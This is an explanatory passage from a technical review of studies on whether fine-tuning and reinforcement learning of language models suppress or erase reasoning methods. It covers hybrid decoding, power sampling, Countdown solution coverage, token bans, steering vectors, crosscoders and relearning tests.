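It follows from the first argument that Sam made dinner, but the second doesn't show that Ann had lunch. Across 7,600 prompts of each kind, most of the models usually completed both kinds of argument with whichever statement hadn't been repeated. A simple rule about repeated names is enough to produce this result, so the models' valid conclusions aren't good evidence of logical reasoning.

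We learn less from the experiment about what the models can do. Chan and colleagues took only the most probable continuation, and a conclusion nearly always follows "Therefore," in text. They also didn't test any tuned models on these prompts, so we can't tell whether the pattern is specific to base models.

In the pass@k dispute, their argument casts more doubt on the evidence from base models' failures than on the evidence from their successes. A base model's low score with one sample per problem is hard to interpret, because some of the failures may not be attempts to solve the problem. A sound solution to a difficult problem is much harder to dismiss as a by-product of plausible text. The solution works whether or not pre-training aimed at correctness, and that is enough to support the claim that the base model already contains the reasoning pattern.

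Chan and colleagues accept that instruction tuning, or steering a base model towards following instructions while it generates, can control for the confound. They are more doubtful about worked examples, because a model may copy the examples' format or answer distribution. Paired prompts are another useful control. Kou and colleagues, for example, used partial solutions with and without a planted error, and a rule based only on surface form would have been unlikely to produce the difference they found. When comparing coverage, researchers can also give both models the same choice of openings and grade the reasoning as well as the answer. The two-token "Okay" opening removed more than half of Olmo 3 7B's failures on MATH-500, so most of those failures were poor evidence of what the model could do.

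## Interventions during generation

Grading a model's normal responses shows which solutions it tends to start, but less about which ones it could finish. Researchers can test this by changing a few tokens while the model is writing, with its weights fixed, and seeing how it continues. Some experiments steer a base model towards a tuned model's choices to see how much of the tuned model's skill the base model can show when given the right start. Others steer a tuned model towards solutions it has stopped using to see whether it can still complete them.

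### Where base and tuned models disagree

The idea that a few tokens might account for most of the difference goes back to Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), who compared Llama 2 with its chat version in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had the 7-billion-parameter chat model respond to 1,000 instructions, always taking its most probable token. At every position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7 per cent of positions and in its top three at 92.2 per cent. Most of the remaining tokens were stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. The disagreements were largest near the start of a response.

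Lin and colleagues took this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. But some of the agreement comes from the method, because at each position the base model received the chat model's text up to that point. Once a response begins "Thank you for asking! The", the base model only has to continue in the same style. The positions where the models disagree may also be important. In a response of 500 tokens, 8 per cent is 40 tokens, and any of them could change the direction of the reasoning. Measuring their importance requires putting the tuned model's tokens into a base model's response and grading the result.

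### Borrowing 4 per cent of the tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, intervened during generation on competition mathematics problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, a reinforcement learning (RL) method, without any SFT. This raised pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They then ran the base and RL models side by side on the same text, sampling each token from the base model unless the two models had different most probable next tokens. In that case, they used the RL model's most probable token, and both models continued from there.

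The RL model supplied about 4 per cent of the tokens in these hybrid responses. Their pass@1 was 18.4 per cent, which recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning (95 per cent interval from 77 to 109). On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered between 87 and 107 per cent of the gain for three model pairs, one from the Llama family.

The hybrid responses averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the length of the base model's own, so four per cent amounts to about 250 tokens per response from the other model. Each became part of the text that the base model continued from. The experiment therefore shows that the base model can write nearly all of a good solution if another model chooses for it where they disagree, but not that the base model would make those choices itself.

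Every hybrid response began with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this word contributes, and how much depends on the later choices:

| Change to the base model's response | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Starts with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Starts with "Alright", then takes the base model's own top token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 36.7% |
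| Takes the RL model's top token wherever the models disagree | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| RL model alone, for comparison | 19.3% | 40.0% |

"Alright" alone recovers 35 per cent of the gain, whereas the two-token opening for Olmo 3 7B recovered about half of the gain on AIME 2024. The 35 per cent figure is also less reliable than the 90.5 per cent, because the base model's pass@1 varied between 8.2 and 10.3 per cent across runs, and adding one more word of the RL model's opening ("Alright, I") reduced the score to 11.6 per cent.

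The later choices add 5.2 points beyond the opening. Some of this gain could come simply from not sampling at uncertain positions, where a random draw may pick a poor token. In the third row of the table, the base model uses its own most likely token at the same kind of position instead of sampling, and this adds only 1.5 points. The other 3.7 points depend on which token the RL model ranks highest.

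### Starting a check at the right moment

Zhang and colleagues examined these later choices in 38 successful hybrid responses to 19 problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Words that open a response or mark a pause, such as "Alright" and "Wait", made up only 2 per cent.

One of those pauses seems to have made the difference on a problem from AIME 2025, which asks how many pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy

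$$12x^2-xy-6y^2=0$$

The left side factorises into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so one of the two brackets must be zero. The first case gives 67 pairs and the second gives 51. Both include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. The base model could factorise the equation, but it never gave 117 in 16 attempts, and two of its responses gave 118. In one hybrid response, just after the text reached 118, the base model's preferred next token would have opened a new section, but the RL model's was "Wait". The response then checked whether the two cases overlap, found that they share (0, 0), and corrected the total. The base model wrote most of this check.

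So here the base model could carry out a piece of diagnostic reasoning that it rarely started, and reinforcement learning made the start more likely. The RL model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. If the word's frequency were what mattered, a simple rule could insert it. Zhang and colleagues tried several such rules without consulting the RL model during generation:

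- Inserting "Wait" whenever the base model began a new section straight after a formula lowered pass@1 from 10.0 to 4.5 per cent.
- Inserting it whenever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens lowered pass@1 to 6.3 per cent. All 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong.
- Raising the probability of "Re", the start of words such as "Re-examining", gave 8.5 per cent, which is within the variation between runs.

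A badly timed "Wait" can interrupt reasoning that was going well, and even a well-timed one may not lead the model to correct a mistake. In a hybrid response to a problem about a rhombus on a hyperbola, the model assumed that the diagonals lie along the axes, then wrote "Wait, is that necessarily the case?" The doubt was justified, but the model kept the assumption and gave the wrong answer.

The base model's probabilities contain information about where the important choices are. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to find the tenth of positions where the two models' predictions differ most, using only the base model's own uncertainty and a few similar features. Given one of these positions and one other, the classifier ranked them correctly about 97 per cent of the time. The base model mostly lacks the right preference at these positions. However, this conclusion comes from fixed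 rules, and a learned rule for when to insert a check might do better.

The hybrid, which borrows the RL model's choices, also keeps much of the variety that the RL model loses. Among 16 responses to a problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, the RL model 3.2 and the hybrid 9.7. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6 per cent of the problems, the RL model 61.4 per cent and the hybrid 67.5 per cent. The hybrid's lead over the RL model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. Using the RL model for 92 per cent of whole responses and the base model for the rest solved only 61.5 per cent. A model can therefore gain most of the accuracy from reinforcement learning without becoming as narrow as the RL model, though this method requires running two models for every token.

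### Sharpening the base model's probabilities

Power sampling uses no second model at all. It tests the idea that reinforcement learning only concentrates probability on reasoning that the base model already finds likely. If that is right, a sampler that does the same thing directly should match the RL model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raise the base model's probability for each complete response y to a power α greater than 1:

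$$p_{\alpha}(y)\propto p(y)^{\alpha}$$

This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately and takes no account of what could follow. Suppose that a response can start with A or B. A leads to a single continuation, and the complete response has a probability of 0.4. B leads to three different continuations with a probability of 0.2 each, so B starts 60 per cent of responses. With α = 4, the two methods weight the first token as follows:

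| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Chance of starting with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 | (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)⁴ = 0.1296 | 16% |
| Power sampling | 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 | 0.2⁴ + 0.2⁴ + 0.2⁴ = 0.0048 | 84% |

Low temperature favours B because B is the more common start. Power sampling favours A because A leads to the most probable complete response.

Nobody can compute these weights for every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate them with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistics. The program generates a block of text, picks a random position in the response so far, and has the model rewrite everything from there. It replaces the old text x with the new text x′ with probability

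$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')^{\alpha}\,q(x\mid x')}{p(x)^{\alpha}\,q(x'\mid x)}\right\}$$

where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x. It repeats this several times, then moves on to the next block. With enough repetitions, the responses follow the target distribution.

Karan and Du report that a sampler using the base model's unchanged weights nearly matches GRPO on MATH-500 and beats it on the programming test HumanEval, without losing diversity over repeated samples. If so, the base model must already have contained the solutions.

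Zhang and colleagues found much smaller benefits. On MATH-500, power sampling raised pass@1 by 2.4 to 3.5 points for three base models, which is 18 to 27 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning. It brought no consistent gain on AIME. Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 9.6 to 13.8 per cent on the 2025 problems, but always taking the most probable token worked about as well (13.3 per cent). On the 2024 problems, Qwen3-4B-Base didn't improve and the larger Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 20.0 to 16.7 per cent.

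The results on the two tests probably differ because power sampling uses no information about which answers are correct. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that the method relies on more probable reasoning being correct more often. Qwen3-4B-Base solves 71 per cent of MATH-500 in ordinary sampling, so its most probable reasoning is usually sound on that test, and sharpening makes the model produce it more consistently. The model solves only 10 per cent of the AIME problems. Its most common answer to the problem about pairs of integers was 168, and sharpening could just make it give that answer more often. Typicality bias sharpens the optimum of RLHF in the same way.

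Power sampling also has difficulty with long responses. On AIME, it increased the share of responses with no final answer from 12 to 22 per cent, and the share that ended in repetition from 7 to 13 per cent. Once a passage starts to repeat itself, the continuation is easy to predict, so sharpening can make repetition more likely. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also identifies a problem with how the sampler chooses positions to rewrite. It picks them uniformly, although the sharpened distribution differs from the original mainly at a few clusters of uncertain tokens, so most of its attempts are spent on text that would hardly change. Better placement may help, but when Zhang and colleagues restricted the rewriting to positions that their classifier had marked as important, pass@1 on AIME was 9.8 per cent, no better than ordinary sampling.

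The poor AIME results are evidence against the view that reinforcement learning merely sharpens the base model, though a better sampler could weaken that evidence. The base model solved as many of these problems as the RL model in 256 attempts, so the results don't show that the RL model's solutions were absent from the base model.

### Every solution to a number puzzle

All of these interventions start from the base model. To test whether fine-tuning erases reasoning patterns, researchers must instead intervene on the tuned model and know which solutions it has stopped using. The number game Countdown suits this test because a program can list every valid solution, which nobody can do for most mathematics problems.

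Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used such a program to list all the solutions to 150 puzzles and group them by their first number and operator. Take the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target 24. Two solutions begin with "4 ×":

- 4 × 7 = 28, then 28 + 5 − 9 = 24
- 4 × 9 = 36, then 36 − 5 − 7 = 24

Other solutions begin differently. For example, (9 − 5) × 7 − 4 = 24 starts with "9 −". The first step is the opening and the rest is the continuation, but this time there is a complete list of what the model could have done.

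Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and sampled 320 responses per puzzle from the base model and from training checkpoints. Solution coverage is the share of a puzzle's valid solutions that appear among these responses.

| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 25 | 0.5% | 41.6% | 18.9% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
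| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Coverage fell by two-thirds between steps 50 and 275, while pass@1 rose less than sixfold. Zhou and Li describe the pass@1 gain as more than fiftyfold, but by their figures it is that large only when measured from step 25.

In this experiment, early reinforcement learning made solutions more common, and later reinforcement learning made many of them rare again. This later fall in coverage doesn't show that tuning removed solutions the base model used to give, because the base model (first row) covered only 9.7 per cent of the solutions, slightly less than the model at the end of training. That score probably understates what the base model could do, since fewer than 3 per cent of its outputs were in a valid format, but nobody knows by how much.

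Coverage fell from 56 to 29 per cent between steps 50 and 275 even on the 58 puzzles that the model solved at both steps, so the later narrowing isn't just a result of the model no longer solving the harder puzzles. In a separate GRPO run that started from an instruction-tuned model, coverage also fell, from 47 to 27 per cent, while accuracy more than tripled.

### Supplying only the first step

To find where the change occurred, Zhou and Li took 1,530 valid solutions written by their program and measured how probable each token was at steps 25 and 275. Before the first operator, the log-probability fell by 4.50 nats per token, making each token about 90 times less likely. From the operator onward, it fell by only 0.28 nats per token, making each one about a quarter less likely.

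That ratio somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because many more tokens come after the operator than before it. Over the whole solution, the first part lost 8.5 nats and the rest lost 3.1, so the first part accounts for about three-quarters of the total fall. The program also wrote the solutions in its own phrasing, so part of the early fall may come from phrasing that the late model no longer uses.

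In a more direct test, Zhou and Li gave the model a puzzle and the start of a first step, such as "Let me try: 4 ×", and counted how often it went on to reach a valid solution from that group. At training step 275, the rate was 1.8 per cent without this opening and 21.2 per cent with it. Supplying the whole first calculation, such as 4 × 7 = 28, raised the rate only slightly further, to 27.6 per cent.

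Part of this twelvefold rise is automatic, since a response that begins with "4 ×" can hardly end up in another group. The share of responses that reached any valid solution, a fairer measure of how much the first step helped, rose from 6.0 to 26.1 per cent. By comparison, if the model had chosen its remaining operations at random, it would have reached the target about 7 per cent of the time.

The model also got better during training at completing these solutions from a supplied first step. Its completion rate rose from 11.3 per cent at step 50 to 21.2 per cent at step 275, even though the later checkpoint started fewer kinds of them.

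The best evidence comes from 28 groups of solutions that the model had used regularly at training step 50 but never used in 320 responses at training step 275. Given the first step of a solution, the later model completed 53 per cent of them, compared with 48 per cent at training step 50. By the definitions used here, training had suppressed these solutions without erasing them. But in a wider sample of 276 groups with no spontaneous use, the model completed only 8.7 per cent from the first step. Some of those solutions may have been erased, may always have been hard, or may need a different start.

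A model may still be able to solve a puzzle even when heavy sampling produces no solution. The late model failed on 33 puzzles that it had solved at step 50, and 2,048 further responses to each produced no solution. Zhou and Li then cut the model's own failed attempts where it was about to try again and added a workable first step, and the model reached a valid solution in 22.7 per cent of trials. With the same cut but no added step, it did so in 11.7 per cent. None of the model's normal responses to these puzzles had contained a readable answer, so some of the original failure was probably due to format rather than arithmetic.

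### From puzzles to ordinary mathematics

Grouping solutions in Countdown is a narrow way to define a reasoning method, but Zhou and Li found a similar pattern in school mathematics. In one GSM8K problem, Henry plans to bake twice as many cookies as last year, bakes 15 more than planned, drops 5, and has 110 left. A solver can work backward to last year's number (110 + 5 = 115, then 115 − 15 = 100, then 100 ÷ 2 = 50) or call it x and solve 2x + 15 − 5 = 110. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B worked backward in 10 of its 59 correct responses. The RLVR version did so in none of 64 and used the equation in 53.

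For this model pair, the comparison does begin with an untuned model. Zhou and Li collected first calculations that the base model often used and gave them to the RLVR version. When given a calculation it had never used in 64 responses, the RLVR version solved the problem 85.0 per cent of the time on GSM8K and 71.3 per cent on MATH-500, almost the same as for all the supplied calculations together (86.3 and 71.5 per cent). However, the test counts only correct answers, so these figures don't establish that the model completed the base model's method. The model could have written 110 + 5 = 115 and then set up its usual equation. The Countdown results are stronger on this point because the program checked which group each solution belonged to.

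Zhou and Li also tried to restore variety without supplying a first step. Asking the late Countdown model for a different method raised its coverage by only 1.4 points. Averaging the weights of its later layers with those from step 50 raised coverage from 11.1 to 15.2 per cent with no loss of accuracy. They conclude that interventions must target the opening and that surface changes such as prompts and temperature don't work, but their own temperature tests make this less clear. At a temperature of 2.0, with a filter to exclude very unlikely tokens, coverage reached 19.4 per cent, while accuracy fell from about 28 to 24 per cent. The weight-averaging and temperature results come from different numbers of puzzles and samples, so they aren't directly comparable, but the late model's own probabilities still seem to contain a good deal of variety.

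Learning to solve the puzzles doesn't require narrowing. Zhou and Li fine-tuned the GRPO run's starting model on examples that showed up to four solutions per puzzle. The resulting model reached 71 per cent coverage and 33 per cent accuracy, compared with 27 per cent coverage and 43 per cent accuracy for the finished GRPO model. When they then trained this fine-tuned model with GRPO, its output became concentrated again. In Olmo 3, by contrast, the entropy of the first calculation stayed roughly level from SFT through RLVR, so reinforcement learning doesn't narrow the opening in every training recipe.

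### Banned words and blocked tokens

The opposite intervention prevents a model from using its preferred words. If tuning had left a model with only one way to respond, this should do a lot of damage. Two studies from 2026 tried this and seem to disagree about whether tuned models are more or less fragile than base models.

In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked models for explanations and advice, with an instruction in the prompt not to use, for example, commas or the word "the". Judges compared each response with one written without the ban. The responses of seven tuned models became 14 to 48 per cent less comprehensive, depending on the model and the judge. Only half of the original factual claims survived in a sample of these responses, so they weren't just more concise. The comprehensiveness of three base models' responses changed much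 less, by between −11 and +7 per cent.

Tuned models could still write full answers while obeying a ban. In tests by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B kept 96 per cent of the original answer's length when it answered freely and then rewrote the answer without the banned item, compared with 49 per cent when it received the ban at the start. The figures were 91 and 52 per cent for Mistral 7B, and 59 and 13 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B. Receiving the ban at the start therefore suppressed most of the missing length, although Qwen may have had real difficulty writing without commas. Banning only the friendly opening phrase made Qwen's answers 40 per cent less comprehensive. As with "Okay" and "Alright", the first few words seem to influence the style of the whole response.

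In *Decoding-Level Taboo*, Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026) put nothing in the prompt. Whenever the most probable next token would have started a new word, their program blocked it and the model had to use its second choice. This happened throughout the response. The table shows the share of GSM8K problems a model still solved, out of those it solved normally:

| Model | Base | Tuned |
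|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 48% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 16% |

Here the tuned models did better in three of the four families. Llama was the exception at this size, but tuning helped its 70-billion-parameter version a lot. In the other three families, the tuned models also faced a harder test, because they gave their first choice a higher probability and blocking it pushed them towards less probable words. The advantage was small for factual questions. Every model failed almost completely at programming, because a keyword such as "return" has no synonym in Python.

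The two results are compatible because the interventions affect different parts of a response. A model that reads a ban in its prompt can change its whole plan before it writes anything, and tuned models often switch to a short answer. Blocking tokens gives the model no warning, so it starts a normal solution and then has to continue the calculation in odd wording. Tuned models seem better at this, possibly because a base model treats clumsy text as a sign of a clumsy author and continues as that author would, much as early checkpoints tended to follow a planted error to the matching wrong answer.

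The base models' apparent stability under the prompt ban is also only weak evidence that they are more flexible. A model's score won't drop if it ignores the ban, and Kamijo and colleagues point out that a ban in the prompt doesn't separate the ability to follow instructions from the ability to reason. The base models' scores also had less room to fall, since judges gave their unrestricted answers about 6 out of 10, compared with 8 to 9 for the tuned models. Llama's tuned version still scored 6.6 under the ban, so its restricted answers were probably no worse than the base model's unrestricted ones.

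Neither study measured whether a model could switch to another method. A model blocked from writing "Then subtract 15" may write "Next, take away 15", which changes the wording but not the reasoning. Blocking the first calculation of a solution, and every rewording of it, would more directly test whether a tuned model has another method.

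## Model internals and retraining: is a lost behaviour suppressed or erased?

When a tuned model can't finish a solution from a supplied first step, the ability may be gone, or the model may only need a different start. More prompting often can't show which is true, but researchers can also read and change the numbers inside the network while it runs, or train the tuned model a little further and see how quickly the behaviour comes back.

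### Activations and steering vectors

For every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called an activation, which later layers use to compute the probability of each possible next token. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the list has 1,536 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 1,536 dimensions. Some directions in that space correspond to recognisable properties of the text, such as its language.

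A steering vector v is a direction that researchers add to the activation h while the model generates text:

$$h' = h + c\,v$$

The number c sets the strength, and the weights stay the same. If adding v makes a model check its work, the network is evidently capable of checking, though it may never do so without help.

### A base model with borrowed timing

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used steering vectors to rebuild the difference between a base model and a "thinking" model, one tuned to reason at length before it answers. To get a list of reasoning behaviours, they averaged the thinking model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each averaged activation as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary. They limited the dictionary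 to 5 to 15 entries for the final models, so that each entry had to stand for a broad type of sentence. Another language model then named each type from examples. For one thinking model, 14 of the 15 names matched a label written by a person.

They next trained one steering vector per behaviour. They fed the thinking model's responses through the base model and found the positions where the two models predicted different next tokens. At each of these positions, they adjusted the vector for the current behaviour until it made the base model more likely to predict the thinking model's token.

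The hybrid generated each response by running both models on the same text. When the models agreed on the next token, the hybrid used it. Otherwise, it steered the base model by adding the vector for whichever behaviour was most active in the thinking model, and used the token the steered model chose. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500. The share of the gap recovered is the hybrid's gain over the base model divided by the thinking model's gain.

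| Base model | Thinking model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ-0.5B | RL | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | RL | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | RL | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 12% |
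| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | SFT | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1-Distill-8B | SFT | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-14B | SFT | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 18% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | SFT | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 23% |

Across this and two other mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered an average of 76 per cent of the gap for the four RL models. Venhoff and colleagues report 11 per cent for the SFT models, but their results give that average only if QwQ-32B is included. Without it, the average is about 8 per cent. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, whereas SFT on another model's reasoning teaches it new ones.

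The three 32-billion-parameter rows are the most convincing because they share a base model and their thinking models score about the same. But the SFT figures may also be low because the vectors were worse. A distilled model has learned its teacher's phrasing as well as its methods, and the vectors had to predict exact tokens, so a base model that can use the method but would word it differently counts as a failure. Venhoff and colleagues accept that limits in their vector training could account for some of the difference.

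### What the thinking model supplies

The title's claim that base models "know how" needs qualifying, because the hybrid relies heavily on the thinking model. During generation, the thinking model determines where to steer and which behaviour to steer towards. The vectors, and the small network that sets their strength, are trained on the thinking model's tokens.

The hybrids need this help to recover most of the gap. With the full method, hybrids based on ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B recovered about 77 per cent of it on two tests. When the program picked the behaviour at random, they recovered 20 to 28 per cent. Steering with random directions of the same length made both models worse than the unsteered base. Steering at random positions also made the smaller model worse, though the larger one recovered 28 per cent.

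So the base model can carry out the steps when a better model determines their timing, much as in the experiment where an RL model supplied 4 per cent of the tokens. Venhoff and colleagues also don't separate steering at the opening from steering later, so some of the recovered gap could come from a better start, as with the "Okay" opening on Olmo 3 7B.

### A signal that the base model doesn't act on

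Steering recovered almost nothing for the Llama pair in the table. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) had studied the same two models in more detail in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, which looked at backtracking. They had GPT-4o mark where the tuned model backtracked in 300 of its responses, then ran those responses through the base model. They averaged the base model's activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually near the start of the previous sentence, and subtracted a comparison average. This gave a direction computed entirely from the base model's activations.

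Adding this direction to the tuned model made it backtrack much more, and at high strengths "wait" and "hmm" made up a large share of its words. A direction computed from the tuned model's own activations had a similar effect. The two directions were closely aligned, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. But neither direction made the base model write "wait" or "hmm" at any strength tested.

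The direction seems to represent something abstract that tends to come before a change of mind, such as doubt about the last step, although nobody has established what. It doesn't simply raise the probability of the word "wait", since it has no significant positive overlap with the directions that do. The base model computes this abstract signal when it reads someone else's reasoning, but the signal leads to backtracking only in the tuned model. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have connected a representation the base model already had to a new response.

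This evidence comes from one model pair. Like other keyword counts, this one can miss backtracking that is worded differently, and it gives a tuned model a higher score for repeating itself without making progress. In one example, the steered model writes "wait" in sentence after sentence about whether 1011 is prime. The direction is also active in much of the text where no backtracking follows, so Ward and colleagues think it is one of several signals involved.

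### Features that only the base model uses

The steering experiments test what a base model already has. To look for what tuning takes away, researchers use a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models at once. It builds a single dictionary of features, with separate weights for reconstructing each model's activations. The relative size of these weights shows which model uses a feature:

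$$R=\frac{\lVert d_{\text{tuned}}\rVert}{\lVert d_{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_{\text{tuned}}\rVert}$$

A feature with R near 0.5 is shared, one near 1 belongs to the tuned model, and one near 0 belongs to the base model.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two models from the same base on the same mathematics data, one by SFT and one by reinforcement learning. Both tuned models shared most features with the base. SFT produced many features that were nearly exclusive to the tuned model and left a noticeable number that only the base model used. Reinforcement learning produced few of either. Scores outside mathematics also changed more after SFT. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 78 to 30 per cent after SFT but only to 76 per cent after reinforcement learning.

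*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that SFT on reasoning data repurposes shared features and suppresses base-only ones. In its experiments, the model didn't learn to reason when training couldn't change the shared features, but it did when training couldn't change the base-only ones. On this evidence, the loss of base-only features is a side effect of SFT that developers could avoid.

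*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that the usual training loss for crosscoders can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. Shi and colleagues used a loss of this kind, so their feature counts may be too high. The difference they found between SFT and reinforcement learning is more credible because they measured both in the same way. A feature that has stopped being active may also return in a different context, and a count of lost features doesn't show whether any of them had a role in reasoning.

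Shi and colleagues also amplified a small set of features in the base models, which corrected 12 to 56 per cent of the answers they tested. They take this to mean that the base model already had the knowledge. But they tested only questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, and most of the tests use four-option questions. On a four-option question, switching at random from a wrong answer to another option would give the right one a third of the time, and most of the gains are not far from that rate.

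### Relearning as a test

A more direct test is to train two models on the same examples of a behaviour: a tuned model that no longer shows it and a control model that never learned it. If tuning only suppressed the behaviour, the tuned model should recover it in far fewer updates than the control needs to learn it. If tuning erased it, both models should need about the same number of updates.

The control matters because large models can learn some things from a handful of examples, so a quick recovery could be new learning. Recovery after 20 updates means little unless we know how many updates learning the behaviour from scratch would take. Researchers can also retrain on data that doesn't teach the missing skill, or give the same training to a model that never lost it. If that model improves just as much, the training is adding something new.

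*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) did much to establish the view that fine-tuning leaves abilities in place. In one experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a small network to count how often the letter a appears in a string, then fine-tuned it to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always appeared exactly one more time than a, so the network could keep counting a and add one. The researchers call such a small addition to an old ability a wrapper. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the original count.

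They also fine-tuned story-writing models to stop using plot twists, then trained them to use twists again. The table shows the percentage of stories with a twist for the fine-tuning method that suppressed twists most, at two learning rates (the size of each update).

| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to avoid twists, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
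| Tuned to avoid twists, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All three models start at the same level, so their behaviour alone wouldn't show which two could once write a twist. Those two learned it faster than the third. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests samples of about 16 stories. The gap between 44 and 31 per cent would then be two stories. Relearning was also faster in the counting experiments. The old ability usually returned within 100 to 1,000 steps, while a control network needed about 4,500. Recovery took about 3,000 steps when the old ability was less useful for the new task.

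### When reasoning traces disappear

Larger models can lose explicit reasoning through ordinary fine-tuning. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions. The training responses explained the answer but had no separate reasoning trace before it. For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the share of chemistry responses with a complete trace fell to zero. Their accuracy rose to between 50 and 57 per cent, so checking only the answers would not have revealed the loss.

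The effect spread to school mathematics, which wasn't in the training data. With its default format, Qwen3-8B wrote a complete trace for only 60 per cent of GSM8K problems, and its accuracy fell to 80 per cent. When it wrote a trace, it was right 98 per cent of the time. These figures imply that it was right in only about 53 per cent of its other responses ((0.80 − 0.60 × 0.98) / 0.40). This suggests that the model could still reason but often didn't start. However, it may have written traces more often on easier problems, which would raise the 98 per cent figure.

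Small details of the training data determined how many reasoning traces disappeared. Llama-R1-8B lost all its chemistry traces when the examples left out the reasoning section, but kept 71 per cent when they included an empty one. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, leaving the section out preserved more traces. Keeping the empty section but excluding it from the training loss preserved many more traces in most of the models, because they were no longer trained to leave the section empty.

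These models had learned to write such traces in post-training, so the results show that later tuning can suppress what earlier tuning taught, but not that it can suppress reasoning patterns learned from human text. Twist and colleagues checked only whether a trace was present, and the chemistry responses still contained explanations, so some of the reasoning may have moved into the answer.

### Recovery in five updates

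In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) fine-tuned a base model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, on its own correct solutions. The base model already solved 94.7 per cent of a set of MATH-500 problems when its response started with an open reasoning section, but without that start it opened one in only 39 per cent of its answers. Fine-tuning taught it no new mathematics but made it open the section every time. Sheikh trained one version, the drilled model, on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. Both scored about 95 per cent.

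Sheikh then trained both versions on 640 everyday instructions at a high learning rate. Neither then started a reasoning section unprompted. When Sheikh started one for them, the once-trained model still solved 94.7 per cent of the problems, but the drilled model solved only 59.3 per cent. After training on a different set, which paired puzzles with bare answers, the drilled model solved only 22.5 per cent. A third version, which saw the drilled model's problems equally often but with a new solution each time, lost nothing, so the damage came from repeating the same texts.

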